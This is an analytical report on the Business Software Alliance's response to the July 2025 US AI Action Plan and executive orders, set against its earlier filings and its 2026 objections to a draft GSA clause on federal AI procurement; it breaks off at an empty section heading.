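# The Business Software Alliance's response to America's AI Action Plan (July 2025)

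## BSA, the Action Plan and the three executive orders

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a trade association of companies that sell software to businesses and governments. On July 23, 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations for keeping the United States ahead in artificial intelligence, and President Trump signed three executive orders on AI. BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, welcomed the plan the same day in a short press statement, *White House AI Action Plan Helps Further AI Adoption* (2025). She commented on only part of what the White House did that day, and BSA's views on the rest appear in documents it wrote at other times for other readers.

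### Whom BSA represents

BSA works from Washington and lobbies in more than 20 markets in the United States, Europe and Asia. For over a decade it did business as "BSA | The Software Alliance", the name on its older papers. In late 2024 its board approved a return to the original name, which BSA (2025) announced on January 6. Espinel has led it since 2013. BSA is tax-exempt and reported lobbying expenses in its tax return for the year to September 2024. On a membership page from 2024, it also offered dues-paying members license-compliance and enforcement programs that bring them sales revenue.

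BSA listed 44 members in a footnote to a July 2026 filing with the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying (*Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment*, 2026). The members include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP, Adobe, Cisco, Workday and OpenAI. The list dates from a year after BSA's July 2025 statement, so a few names may have changed in between.

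These companies earn money from AI in different ways. OpenAI and Cohere develop large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and sell access to them. Microsoft and Oracle rent out the cloud computing that models run on. Many other members add AI features to a product they already sell, often using a model that another company trained. In the 2026 filing, BSA gives the example of a work-management platform with AI features that prioritize tasks. The seller can switch those features off and still deliver what the customer bought.

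A company in that position benefits when its customers adopt AI, whoever built the underlying model. This probably explains why BSA talks about adoption so much more than about the race to build the most capable system. Brody (2025), in *BSA Releases AI Adoption Agenda* for Punchbowl News, summarized the association's view that winning the race also means getting as many people as possible to use the technology. The same position makes many members wary of rules that hold a seller responsible for how someone else trained a model. In 2026, BSA asked GSA to apply a draft contract clause only to LLM developers, not to the firms that build on their models. OpenAI, a BSA member, is one of those developers. BSA wanted the clause softened for developers too, but the request suggests that the firms that build on models have more influence in the association than the few that train them.

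### From the January order to the July plan

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave three senior advisers 180 days to send him an action plan for sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance". The 180 days ended on July 22, and the White House published the Action Plan the next day.

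In between, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a request for information (RFI), a notice in which an agency invites public views before it acts. An agency need only read the replies to an RFI, whereas it must normally respond to significant comments on a proposed binding rule. The National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) on OSTP's behalf on February 6. Anyone could submit one reply of up to 15 pages by March 15. The notice listed many possible topics, from chips and energy to procurement and export controls, and included a promise that the drafters would consider the comments. Each respondent also had to agree that the government could reuse the contents "without attribution", so a commenter would have no credit line to point to if its idea appeared in the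 plan.

On March 21, the law firm Mintz (2025) reported an early count of 8,755 comments received by OSTP. NITRD, the federal coordination office that collected the replies, has 10,068 responses on its official page, after staff removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. Most came from private individuals. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 from companies, nonprofits, academics, professional associations and non-federal public bodies. BSA's response, one of these, is dated March 12, three days before the deadline, and BSA (2025) posted it with a summary of five recommendations.

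Trade associations file comments because the comment period is one of the few points at which outsiders can put specific requests to officials who are still drafting. A joint filing also lets dozens of companies take a shared position without each defending it under its own name, though members can still file their own comments. The association must first find out what its members can agree on. When OSTP issued another RFI in September 2025, a BSA spokesperson told Mitchell (2025, *BSA Comments on White House AI Adoption RFI*) that the association would gather feedback from its members and then respond. A BSA filing is therefore best read as common ground among companies with partly different interests, and any one member may want more or less than it asks for.

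### What the Action Plan recommends

The plan runs to 28 pages and, by the count in the White House (2025) announcement, contains more than 90 policy actions under three pillars:

- Accelerate AI Innovation;
- Build American AI Infrastructure; and
- Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security.

The first pillar covers regulation, open models, the workforce, research and the government's own use of AI. The second covers data centers, electricity, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third covers exports, export controls and the national-security risks of advanced models. Each section of the plan states an aim in a paragraph or two, then lists "Recommended Policy Actions," many of them with a lead agency. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the full text in an online archive of AI policy documents.

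IAPP describes the AI Action Plan as an advisory document without force of law or direct authority over federal agencies. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte also calls the plan's goals nonbinding in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025). Each recommendation takes effect only if an agency acts on it under its existing powers, the president issues an order, or Congress passes a statute.

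**Federal procurement.** *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) treats federal buying as a core part of the administration's AI agenda. The plan supports that view with several proposals that would mean more customers for BSA's members. The main one is an "AI procurement toolbox", which GSA would manage with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Any agency could use it to choose among several models while complying with privacy, data-governance and transparency laws, to adapt a model to its own needs, and to see how other agencies use AI. The White House also wants every agency to ensure, as far as practicable, that employees whose work could benefit from advanced language models have access to them and training in their use. The Department of Defense would seek agreements with cloud providers for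 priority access to computing in a national emergency.

The plan makes another procurement recommendation separately, in a passage on free speech. The government would contract only with developers of frontier (the most advanced) LLMs who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Unlike the toolbox, which makes AI easier to sell to the government, this recommendation adds a condition to the sale. It is addressed to developers and doesn't specify what a company should do if it sells the government a product built on another firm's model.

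The White House wants to sell the whole American "AI technology stack", from computing hardware and models to finished applications and technical standards, to any country that joins what it calls America's AI alliance. The Department of Commerce would collect proposals for full-stack export packages from industry consortia and select among them. Other bodies, including the State Department and the Export-Import Bank, would then help to close deals that meet American security requirements. The White House says it fears that countries that cannot buy American AI will turn to America's rivals.

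The same pillar also calls for tighter export controls. Commerce and other offices would explore location checks on advanced chips to ensure that none are in countries of concern, and would work with the intelligence agencies to catch diverted shipments. Commerce would also write new controls on component sub-systems of chipmaking equipment, since existing controls cover the major systems but omit many of the parts. The United States would press allies to adopt matching rules. If allies supplied the restricted goods themselves, it could respond with secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Most of these measures concern chips and the machines that make them, which few of BSA's members sell. One broader recommendation promotes joint controls with other countries on "the AI tech stack",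 which could include software.

**Federal money for states.** The White House says the federal government should keep AI-related funding away from states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but should not interfere with "states' rights to pass prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to ...". The recommended action is narrower than the call to withhold funding suggests. OMB would work with agencies that run AI-related discretionary funding programs to ensure that, consistent with applicable law, they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules may hinder the effectiveness of the specific award. The White House also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934.

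The White House never defines a burdensome law. TechTarget reported complaints about this, including one from the consumer organization Consumer Reports that states could not tell which federal funds were at risk. Bloomberg Government noted in *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025) that the plan had revived fears of federal preemption.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It rests on the constitutional rule that federal law is supreme, and it requires a statute from Congress or a regulation that an agency issues under one. Under a funding condition, by contrast, a state may lose a grant but keeps its law. Congress had just declined to include a moratorium on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget bill, despite White House support. IAPP reads the funding proposal as the same idea, taken as far as the executive branch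 can take it without legislation. The FCC review might go beyond funding, because a finding of interference could support a claim that federal communications law overrides a state's rules. For a company that sells one product in all fifty states, preemption could replace many sets of obligations with one, although that one might be stricter than some of those it replaced.

### The three executive orders

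Unlike the plan, the orders bind federal agencies, within the limits of the president's powers. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), requires agencies to buy only LLMs that meet its requirements for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), gives the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the export program described in the plan.

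Executive Order 14318, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), speeds up the approval of large AI data centers and the equipment and power supply they depend on. It defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work. A project qualifies for help if it adds that much load, its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. The help includes loans, grants, tax incentives, sites on federal land, and lighter environmental review. Trump's order establishes a presumption that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not amount to substantial federal control, and so does not by itself trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. BSA members that run cloud services have the most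 to gain directly, while the others benefit indirectly through the supply and price of computing.

### Four kinds of document

Espinel's July statement is a press release, which BSA wrote for reporters and for the officials it was thanking. Within a day, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) reprinted most of it among dozens of tributes, leaving out Espinel's closing lines about adoption and about working with Congress. Such a statement is good evidence of what an association wants to be seen supporting, but weaker evidence of its influence. Espinel credited the plan with advancing BSA's recommendations on AI talent, but in the same collection Anthropic and the National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors also found their own recommendations in the plan. Espinel did not mention the export proposals, and that omission is even harder to interpret.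 Lack of room does not explain it, because the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, praised those proposals in a shorter statement. The omission may reflect disagreement among members, low priority, or just a wish to stay with the theme of adoption.

BSA published its *US Enterprise AI Adoption Agenda* (2025) on July 21, two days before the Action Plan and too late to shape it. The paper belongs to a series that also covers the European Union, India, Japan and other markets. It groups BSA's proposals under talent, infrastructure and data, and governance, the same headings Espinel used on July 23 to sort the contents of the Action Plan. Associations choose the subject and timing of such position papers, which set out general aims and seldom have to deal with the wording of an actual rule.

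BSA uses its blog to connect such papers to the news. In an August 2025 post, BSA (2025) argued that the Adoption Agenda and the Action Plan align on key themes. Their headings do align, but the post was written to show agreement, so it is a poor source on how the two documents differ.

Formal filings are the most specific of the four because they respond to an agency's question or draft, and a general answer would be of little use to the agency or the association. In the July 2026 filing, BSA proposed replacement sentences for individual definitions in GSA's draft. It was polite there too, opening by saying that it shared the administration's goal of wider AI use in government before arguing that the draft clause would thwart that goal. Filings have their own bias, since an association may ask for more than it expects to get, and its warnings about the cost of a rule come from the companies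 that would pay it.

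## The July statement compared with BSA's March filing

On July 21, before the plan came out, Aaron Cooper, BSA's senior vice president of global policy, told reporters that the association would especially welcome anything that promoted AI adoption, which Cooper called the key factor in national competitiveness. Mitchell (2025), in *BSA Encourages AI Adoption as Key Priority in White House AI Action*, reported that BSA also hoped for "clear and globally consistent expectations", support for infrastructure and an AI-ready workforce. Almost any federal plan in favor of AI would have met that standard. Two days later, Espinel judged the published plan on much the same themes.

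### What Espinel praised

Espinel called the plan a roadmap "anchored on the adoption of technology" and said that countries that adopt AI effectively are best placed to lead economically. By that measure, economic leadership depends on how many banks, hospitals and agencies use AI, not on which laboratory has the best model. Brody reported that BSA was worried about figures showing that only about 30% of American workers use products like those its members sell.

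The plan gives Espinel some support. In the section on adoption, the White House describes the bottleneck as slow uptake, particularly in large established organizations, and not necessarily a shortage of models or tools. It also wants defense and intelligence officials to regularly compare how far American and rival national-security agencies have adopted AI. But "anchored" overstates the plan's emphasis on adoption. The first pillar opens with the aim of having the most powerful AI systems in the world, and only three of the 15 headings under it on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page concern adoption. Most of the other two pillars covers data centers, power, chips and security.

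Her most specific claim was that the plan advances "key BSA recommendations" on an AI skills curriculum, access to training and real-time workforce data. The plan's text in AGORA provides good support for the claim about training. The Treasury would issue guidance to help employers reimburse AI training tax-free, and the Department of Labor would use available funds to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI.

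The other two claims match the plan less closely. The White House wants existing vocational courses and apprenticeships to include AI skills, but it does not propose a general AI curriculum; the only "AI-specific curriculum" in the plan is for military colleges. Statistical agencies would study AI's effects on jobs using data "they already collect", and a new research hub at the Department of Labor would produce recurring analyses. These would probably be useful to BSA, but the plan does not call for real-time data.

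On infrastructure, Espinel praised the emphasis on "reliable energy resources". The White House was more specific, saying it wants to stop power plants from closing early, connect new sources that can run on demand, and reduce environmental review for data centers. In the White House collection of tributes, the National Mining Association interpreted the passage on existing power plants as an acknowledgement that coal is essential to American leadership in AI. Espinel's wording is equally consistent with a preference for coal, nuclear, or geothermal power.

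She then turned to standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It does not regulate companies, and its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a NIST unit that evaluates advanced models; the Commerce Department renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Under the plan, NIST and CAISI would publish guidelines for agencies that evaluate their own AI systems. NIST would also bring companies and public bodies together to develop national standards in fields such as healthcare and energy, and CAISI would test the most advanced models for national-security risks. Software sellers have a practical interest in this work because the White House lists the lack of clear risk-mitigation standards among the reasons that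 hospitals and other cautious customers are slow to adopt AI.

Espinel did not mention the plan's more political assignments, which were for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework and for CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. She also said the work of NIST and CAISI was a foundation for "promoting international collaboration on AI". The White House is warier of such collaboration. It supports cooperation among like-minded nations, but complains that too many international bodies have advocated burdensome regulation, and it wants American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in them.

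Finally, she said the plan "streamlines government procurement processes". The present tense overstates what had happened, since the White House had only recommended that agencies build the tools that might do this.

### What she left out

BSA expressed no reservations in the July statement. Espinel did not mention the export program, export controls, or the proposed limits on funding for states, although BSA had given a reporter its view on state law the week before. Hilu (2025), in *BSA SVP Global Policy Aaron Cooper Calls for Federal AI Framework*, quoted Cooper's warning that a "patchwork of 50 different state laws" would make AI harder to use.

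The statement also doesn't mention any of the three executive orders, including the one on data centers, which bears directly on the infrastructure that Espinel praised. The omission may mean very little, since her stated subject was the plan. But the statement doesn't show, for instance, whether BSA supported the ideological-neutrality rule for language models.

### The five recommendations of March

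BSA summarized its March filing in five numbered recommendations. The table compares that summary, not the full filing, with the Action Plan and the July statement, so a detail missing from the summary could change a mark. For the plan, "matched" means the White House recommends most of what BSA requested. For the statement, it means Espinel covered the main subject of the request.

| March recommendation | Action Plan | July statement |
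|---|---|---|
| 1. Streamline and strengthen federal agencies' trustworthy and secure adoption of AI | **Matched.** Shared procurement toolbox; access to AI tools and training for staff | **Matched.** Praise for simpler procurement |
| 2. Invest more in research and AI infrastructure, including the National AI Research Resource, a technical initiative on AI science, and open source | **Matched.** All three subjects appear, but without sums of money | **Partly matched.** Infrastructure and energy only |
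| 3. Engage internationally on digital trade, compatible AI policies and technical standards | **Partly matched.** Diplomacy on standards and governance; no digital trade policy | **Partly matched.** A clause on international collaboration |
| 4. Strengthen education and workforce development | **Matched.** Training, retraining and apprenticeships | **Matched.** The most detailed praise in the statement |
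| 5. Use copyright law's flexibility to enable AI training, and protect AI-assisted works and software | **Absent** | **Absent** |

As the second row illustrates, Espinel's silence on a subject does not show that BSA disliked what the White House had done. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power, models and data. In March, BSA asked the White House to expand it, and it asked again on May 22 in comments on the government's AI research strategy. The White House then recommended bringing in more resources from technology companies and preparing a permanent operation that could serve more researchers. Espinel did not mention this, though it was a clear success for BSA.

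BSA also made a broader request outside the numbered list. Mitchell (2025), in *BSA Urges White House to Advocate for Streamlined Standards, International Engagement*, quoted it as asking for "one, harmonized, flexible, and workable standard for AI governance", partly to avoid different rules in each state. The plan does not contain such a standard. The White House proposes to review federal rules that hinder AI and to consider state rules in funding decisions, which could reduce some conflicts but would not create a common set of duties.

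### Copyright and AI training

The fifth recommendation, on copyright, is the only one that the Action Plan does not address. BSA wants fair use, the doctrine in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent, to cover the copying of works to train AI models. BSA also asked the White House to ensure that people can hold copyright in AI outputs to which they have contributed enough creativity, and to protect software that incorporates AI outputs. The plan's one reference to intellectual property concerns security risks to American AI companies, not whose books and code those companies may copy.

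Trump did raise copyright in a speech at an AI summit the same day, which is easy to confuse with the plan. Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025) attributes the threat to the plan in its title, but reports that the Association of American Publishers had responded positively to aspects of the plan before Trump spoke. This suggests that publishers had not found a threat to copyright in the plan's text.

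BSA returned to the subject between March and July, sending OSTP and the US Patent and Trademark Office a long submission on AI and copyright on May 8. BSA (2025) argued that training may involve two sets of copies: those a developer makes to assemble the training data, and temporary ones in a computer's memory while the model learns from it. The public sees neither set. The developer uses them to extract statistical patterns, such as which words tend to follow which, and copyright does not protect such patterns. BSA therefore argued that the copies don't compete with the original works and should normally count as fair use.

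BSA accepted that fair use depends on the facts of each case, so nobody can say in advance that every use of copyrighted works in AI will qualify. It also supported voluntary tools that let website owners opt out of training, and full compensation when an AI system's output infringes copyright. This position is more moderate than the March summary suggests, probably because BSA's members own valuable software copyrights and also license other people's work.

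The July statement includes Espinel's praise but none of this history. It does not mention that the White House had passed over a request BSA had made to it twice in the preceding five months.

### The Adoption Agenda and the August comparison

In the Adoption Agenda of July 21, BSA argued that policies to encourage trustworthy and secure AI in businesses can spread AI's benefits widely. BSA can encourage every country to compete on adoption, and it makes similar arguments outside the United States. BSA's *AI Global Adoption* uses nearly the same sentence about winning with AI for the American and Japanese agendas, and it also describes broad adoption as a strategic priority for Southeast Asia.

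On August 15, BSA compared the agenda with the Action Plan in a blog post. The post's table has eight rows: cybersecurity, infrastructure and data, international coordination, governance and trust, open government data, procurement, research, and workforce. BSA concluded that both documents recognize "each of these steps", but some entries in the table do not support this conclusion.

The row on governance and trust shows the difficulty, because its two sides list mostly different things. For itself, BSA lists national privacy and cybersecurity frameworks, risk-based AI governance, and harmonized policy across countries. For the White House, it lists "interagency alignment" and American leadership in global governance and standards.

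A comprehensive national privacy law, which Congress would have to pass, would set duties for companies that handle personal data and give consumers the same protection in every state. Interagency alignment means that federal departments coordinate their own work. The plan would do this mainly through the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer Council, where officials responsible for AI in different agencies would meet and work with bodies such as the Federal Privacy Council. Even if the White House carried out that whole recommendation, a software company could still face the same privacy laws as before. The plan mentions privacy elsewhere, for example in the terms for the procurement toolbox, but it doesn't propose a new privacy law for business.

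The other items in the row are closer matches. The White House proposes guidance on AI vulnerabilities and a center for sharing information about threats, though these fall short of a national cybersecurity framework. Its work on evaluations could help regulators match their requirements to the risk of a particular use. On harmonization, both sides want countries to adopt common approaches, but the White House wants those approaches to reflect American values, while an exporter might accept any sensible common rule, whoever wrote it. A fair mark for the row would be "partly matched", with the privacy law absent.

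Some of the other rows match more closely. BSA wants federal data to be easier to use for AI, and the White House recommends concrete steps, including regulations on secure access to federal data and an online portal for a national data service. The workforce row is also a close match. In it, BSA describes the White House as "studying AI's impact on the labor market", which is more accurate than Espinel's reference to real-time data.

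Elsewhere the post goes beyond the plan. BSA credits the White House with a commitment to boost research funding, but the plan only recommends investing in research and prioritizing certain fields, and it sets no budget. The procurement row includes "model contract language", which the plan does not propose. The row on international coordination pairs BSA's request for fewer restrictions on cross-border data flows with the White House's interest in working with allies on standards and exports. Readers can find BSA's differences with the plan below the table, where BSA repeats its call for a federal privacy law and comments on export controls and federal AI law.

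### Agreement and influence

Three of BSA's five recommendations have good matches in the plan, and it would be natural to credit BSA with some of them. The difficulty is that so many others asked for the same things. In IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by a Washington think tank, 721 of the published responses came from organizations. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 separate recommendations from them, so its figures are approximate, but they give an idea of the crowd:

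| Subject | Recommendations IFP counted |
|---|---:|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 |
| Talent and education | 662 |
| Government procurement | 476 |

IFP also found that requests to fund or provide computing through NAIRR were among the main themes in both infrastructure and basic science. The Hill reported in March that the industry's proposals "largely overlap". The drafters would have read many requests for research computing, AI training and easier procurement even without BSA's filing.

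Officials may not have needed BSA's requests. NAIRR was already running as a pilot, and Trump had signed an executive order on AI education in April 2025, which the plan cites as a step already taken. Some of BSA's members could also reach the administration directly. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* covers separate proposals from Microsoft, for example. If an official did borrow an idea from the software industry, it would be hard to tell whether it came from BSA or from one of its members.

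By IFP's count, about 95% of the responses from individuals concerned AI and copyright, and many of these people were worried about artists. Meta, by contrast, wanted an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use, and PYMNTS reported that OpenAI and Google took a similar position. AI Progress (2025), an industry-minded coalition, also stressed the role of existing copyright law in its response. The White House left copyright out of the plan despite the number of comments and the agreement among large companies, which is a reason to be cautious about using either to explain what the plan does include.

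Better evidence of BSA's influence would be an unusual proposal or distinctive wording that appeared in its filing and then in the plan. An early draft of the plan that changed after BSA commented, or an account from one of the drafters, would also help. The White House (2025) announced in April that it had published the responses, so researchers can look for shared wording, but BSA's five summary points are too general for that test. BSA may still have helped to persuade officials as one voice among hundreds, and an association can reasonably regard that as part of its job.

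The White House's decision to reprint Espinel's praise does not show that officials had read BSA's March filing. They were collecting endorsements from many industries, and their list includes American Beverage and the National Association of Realtors. It also includes separate entries for Box, IBM, Salesforce, Workday and Zoom, all BSA members. This shows that the administration valued public support from these companies, which gave it a reason to print their praise whether or not anyone had read the filing.

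## Federal procurement: praise in the statement, objections in the filings

BSA's first recommendation in March 2025 was streamlined, secure government use of AI. BSA was still asking for simpler procurement three months after Espinel credited the Action Plan with it. In its October 27 reply to OSTP's second RFI, BSA (2025) recommended "enhancing efforts to reform federal procurement policies" and searching for federal rules that hold back adoption.

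By then agencies were also waiting for instructions on a new condition for AI purchases. Trump had ordered the condition on the same day Espinel praised the plan.

### Executive Order 14319

The White House justifies the order on the grounds that the government is a customer. It accepts that the federal government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market, but argues that agencies must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. For example, it cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures.

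Agencies may therefore buy only LLMs that follow two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars it from manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

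Trump gave OMB 120 days, until November 20, 2025, to tell agencies how to apply the principles. The guidance had to allow for technical limitations and let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle through disclosure, for example by showing the agency the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's answers). OMB published the guidance in December as memorandum M-26-04. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the memorandum as imposing transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors.

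After the guidance, every new federal contract for an LLM must require compliance with the principles, as far as the law allows. Agencies must also revise existing contracts where practicable, and they had 90 days to adopt procedures for checking the models they buy. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency may end the contract and charge the vendor decommissioning costs. The order does not define these costs, which presumably include shutting the system down and moving its data elsewhere. It also does not distinguish between a vendor that trained the model and one that built a product on it, so a vendor could be charged because of how another company developed the model.

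BSA does not appear to have commented publicly on the order in July 2025. A Nextgov article about the order quoted BSA, but only on the federal standards bodies. BSA's detailed criticism came on July 23, 2026, exactly a year after the signing, when GSA was turning the principles into contract language.

### From the March draft to the June draft

Many agencies buy software through contracts that GSA has negotiated, so one GSA clause can set terms for much of the government. On March 6, 2026, GSA published a draft of clause 552.239-7001 with its plans for the next update of these contracts. The agency first allowed two weeks for comments. After companies asked for more time, GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and left the clause out of that update, as the law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

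GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, was stricter than the Trump order it was meant to carry out. The order covers LLMs, but GSA applied its principles to all AI systems. GSA also left out the order's time for vendors to fix problems and its exception for judgments that the user requests or can see.

Other terms in the draft had little to do with ideology. The government would receive a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's own policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* links the draft to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI developer that is not on BSA's membership list. The Pentagon had reportedly demanded to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes".

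BSA (2026) responded on April 1, arguing that the terms would make it harder for agencies to buy low-cost commercial AI. It asked GSA to clarify the ban on foreign AI, exempt more commercial products, give contractors stronger intellectual property rights, and allow enough time for implementation.

GSA published a much-revised draft on June 17. In the accompanying notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the agency said it was seeking more comments before acting because the issue is complex.

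| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses |
| Government's license | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the particular contract |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited, including components | Preference for US-controlled LLMs; incidental foreign components allowed if they pose no security or control risk |
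| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for any "Service Provider" | Contractor passes on separate terms to companies in four defined roles |
| Unbiased AI Principles | Required, with DEI named as a dogma | Required, without the reference to DEI |
| Decommissioning costs | Contractor liable after termination for breaking the principles | Liable only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, up to a cap |

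These changes met part of what BSA had requested in April. BSA thanked GSA for several of the changes, then filed 18 pages of comments on the rest.

### Coverage, open source and ownership

BSA's most important request was to limit the clause to LLM developers and other companies that build and run custom systems for the government. BSA also objected to GSA's exception for incidental AI, which depended on the purpose of the purchase. An agency may have several purposes, and they may change, so BSA wanted the exception to depend on the nature of the product.

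BSA's replacement wording would exempt any LLM inside a commercial software application, data service or cloud service. Read literally, it would exempt most of what BSA's members sell, and perhaps some developers' own chatbots, since those are commercial cloud services too. BSA fairly objected that the test was unpredictable, but its wording would have left the clause covering very little.

On foreign AI, BSA was mainly concerned about open-source software and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The June draft allowed incidental foreign components only if they met tests of foreign control. BSA argued that companies often cannot apply such tests. Developers routinely adapt an open model, use its outputs to train a smaller one, and release the result under a new name, and the documentation may not mention the original. GSA had not specified how far back a seller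 must trace a model's origins. BSA also worried that the clause could cover research comparing a company's own models with foreign ones, even if no foreign model handles government data.

BSA therefore wanted GSA to allow foreign open models that meet existing security requirements, such as those of FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. But in a question to commenters, GSA also raised the risk that someone with control over a model could covertly change its outputs or influence government decisions. Secure hosting protects the data but does not show how a model was trained. If a model's ancestry is as hard to trace as BSA says, the rule would be hard to follow, but a cautious buyer would also have a reason to want such a rule.

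The dispute over ownership was about what counts as work done for the government. GSA wanted the government to own "custom developments", including configurations and enhancements. BSA gave the example of a company that improves fraud detection for customers worldwide and makes small adjustments for one agency. If the agency owned the improvement, the company might be unable to offer it to anyone else. BSA proposed that the government own only what it alone commissioned and paid for.

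GSA also defined the government's data to include many of the logs and other records that a system generates. BSA objected that companies need these records to detect attacks and keep a service running. Some of what GSA counted as "outputs" was not really new content, such as a suggestion to click "view status update", a command already built into the product.

GSA would have prohibited contractors from using government data to train or improve models for other customers. BSA wanted companies to be allowed to improve their products with the prompts agencies enter and the answers they receive, provided that either the work benefits only the government or the company does not identify the government or disclose its confidential information. BSA also pointed out that a company cannot remove particular data from a model after training on it. That is a practical objection to a deletion rule, but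 also a good argument for GSA's ban on training with the data.

### A seller that cannot bind its supplier

Suppose an agency buys software to process benefit claims. The software has an assistant that summarizes each claim using a model the seller licenses from another company and accesses over the internet. That company is not a party to the agency's contract with the seller.

The June draft defined four roles: the developer supplies the model, the system operator hosts it, the system integrator adapts it to a particular use, and the service provider delivers the finished product. Here the seller adapts the model and delivers the product, while the model firm is the developer and probably the operator. The seller would have to persuade the model firm to accept the government's terms for those two roles. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) observed in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding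 Rules for LLM Contractors* that the obligations could reach companies that were not party to the main contract.

The model developer may refuse the requirements, since it licenses the same model to many customers on standard terms and would gain little from one agency's order. BSA said its members were being asked to "flow up" requirements to suppliers over whom they have no leverage. If the developer refuses, the seller could look for another model, give up the sale, or sign and accept the risk. A seller using a downloaded open-weight model might have nobody to negotiate with. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, also called the obligations for developers of such models unworkable.

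Suppose the agency tests the assistant and finds its summaries ideologically biased. The seller can rewrite the assistant's instructions, add filters or change models, but it cannot retrain a model that belongs to someone else. If these fixes fail, the agency could terminate the contract and charge the seller for decommissioning.

BSA proposed that sellers disclose which models they use and let the agency decide whether to accept them. If GSA kept the supply-chain duties, BSA said, a seller should be able to rely on its suppliers' audit reports and written certifications unless it actually knew of a violation. BSA also cited a June letter in which three senators complained that prime contractors would be liable for AI subcontractors. A recent defense law will limit the clauses that the Pentagon can require in subcontracts for commercial products. BSA acknowledged that the law does not bind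 GSA and was not yet in effect. But the Pentagon buys heavily through GSA contracts, so a seller might eventually face two sets of rules under one contract.

The government can reasonably reply that the agency has even less leverage over the model firm than the seller does, and that the seller chose the model. If the seller's duties did not extend to the model firm, that firm could receive confidential claims without promising to protect them. This reply is strong for data protection, because the model firm handles the files, but weaker for ideological neutrality, where the seller could be held responsible for a fault it did not cause and cannot repair.

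### BSA on the Unbiased AI Principles

BSA called implementing the principles "infeasible", though it did not ask GSA to abandon them or say whether it agreed with them. LLMs produce answers from probabilities, so no company can guarantee that every answer is accurate. BSA argued that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" do not translate into technical measures that would stop a determined user from getting a partisan answer. It also saw a conflict between GSA's instruction to reduce bias and a neutrality rule that might discourage companies from filtering outputs.

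BSA objected to GSA's plan to use its own benchmarks and keep the methods secret unless it took action against a contractor. Some secrecy is defensible, because a developer that knows the questions can prepare a model to pass them. But a company also needs to know before it bids what standard it must meet. BSA proposed widely accepted public benchmarks, advance notice, and limits on how often agencies could test. It also noted that many contractors could not supply the automated testing tools GSA wanted.

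BSA then asked GSA to "simply advise" contractors to use commercially reasonable efforts, to make the government responsible for the models it operates, and to remove liability for decommissioning costs. GSA could not grant all of this, because Trump had directed agencies by executive order to make compliance a contract term and to charge vendors for decommissioning costs. BSA had a better argument in the order's limits, since the White House had told OMB to avoid over-prescription and to accept disclosure as one way to comply.

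BSA was also concerned about the False Claims Act, under which a company can owe damages for knowingly making a false claim for government money. An uncertain standard is riskier for a company that must certify compliance with it.

### The civil-society objections

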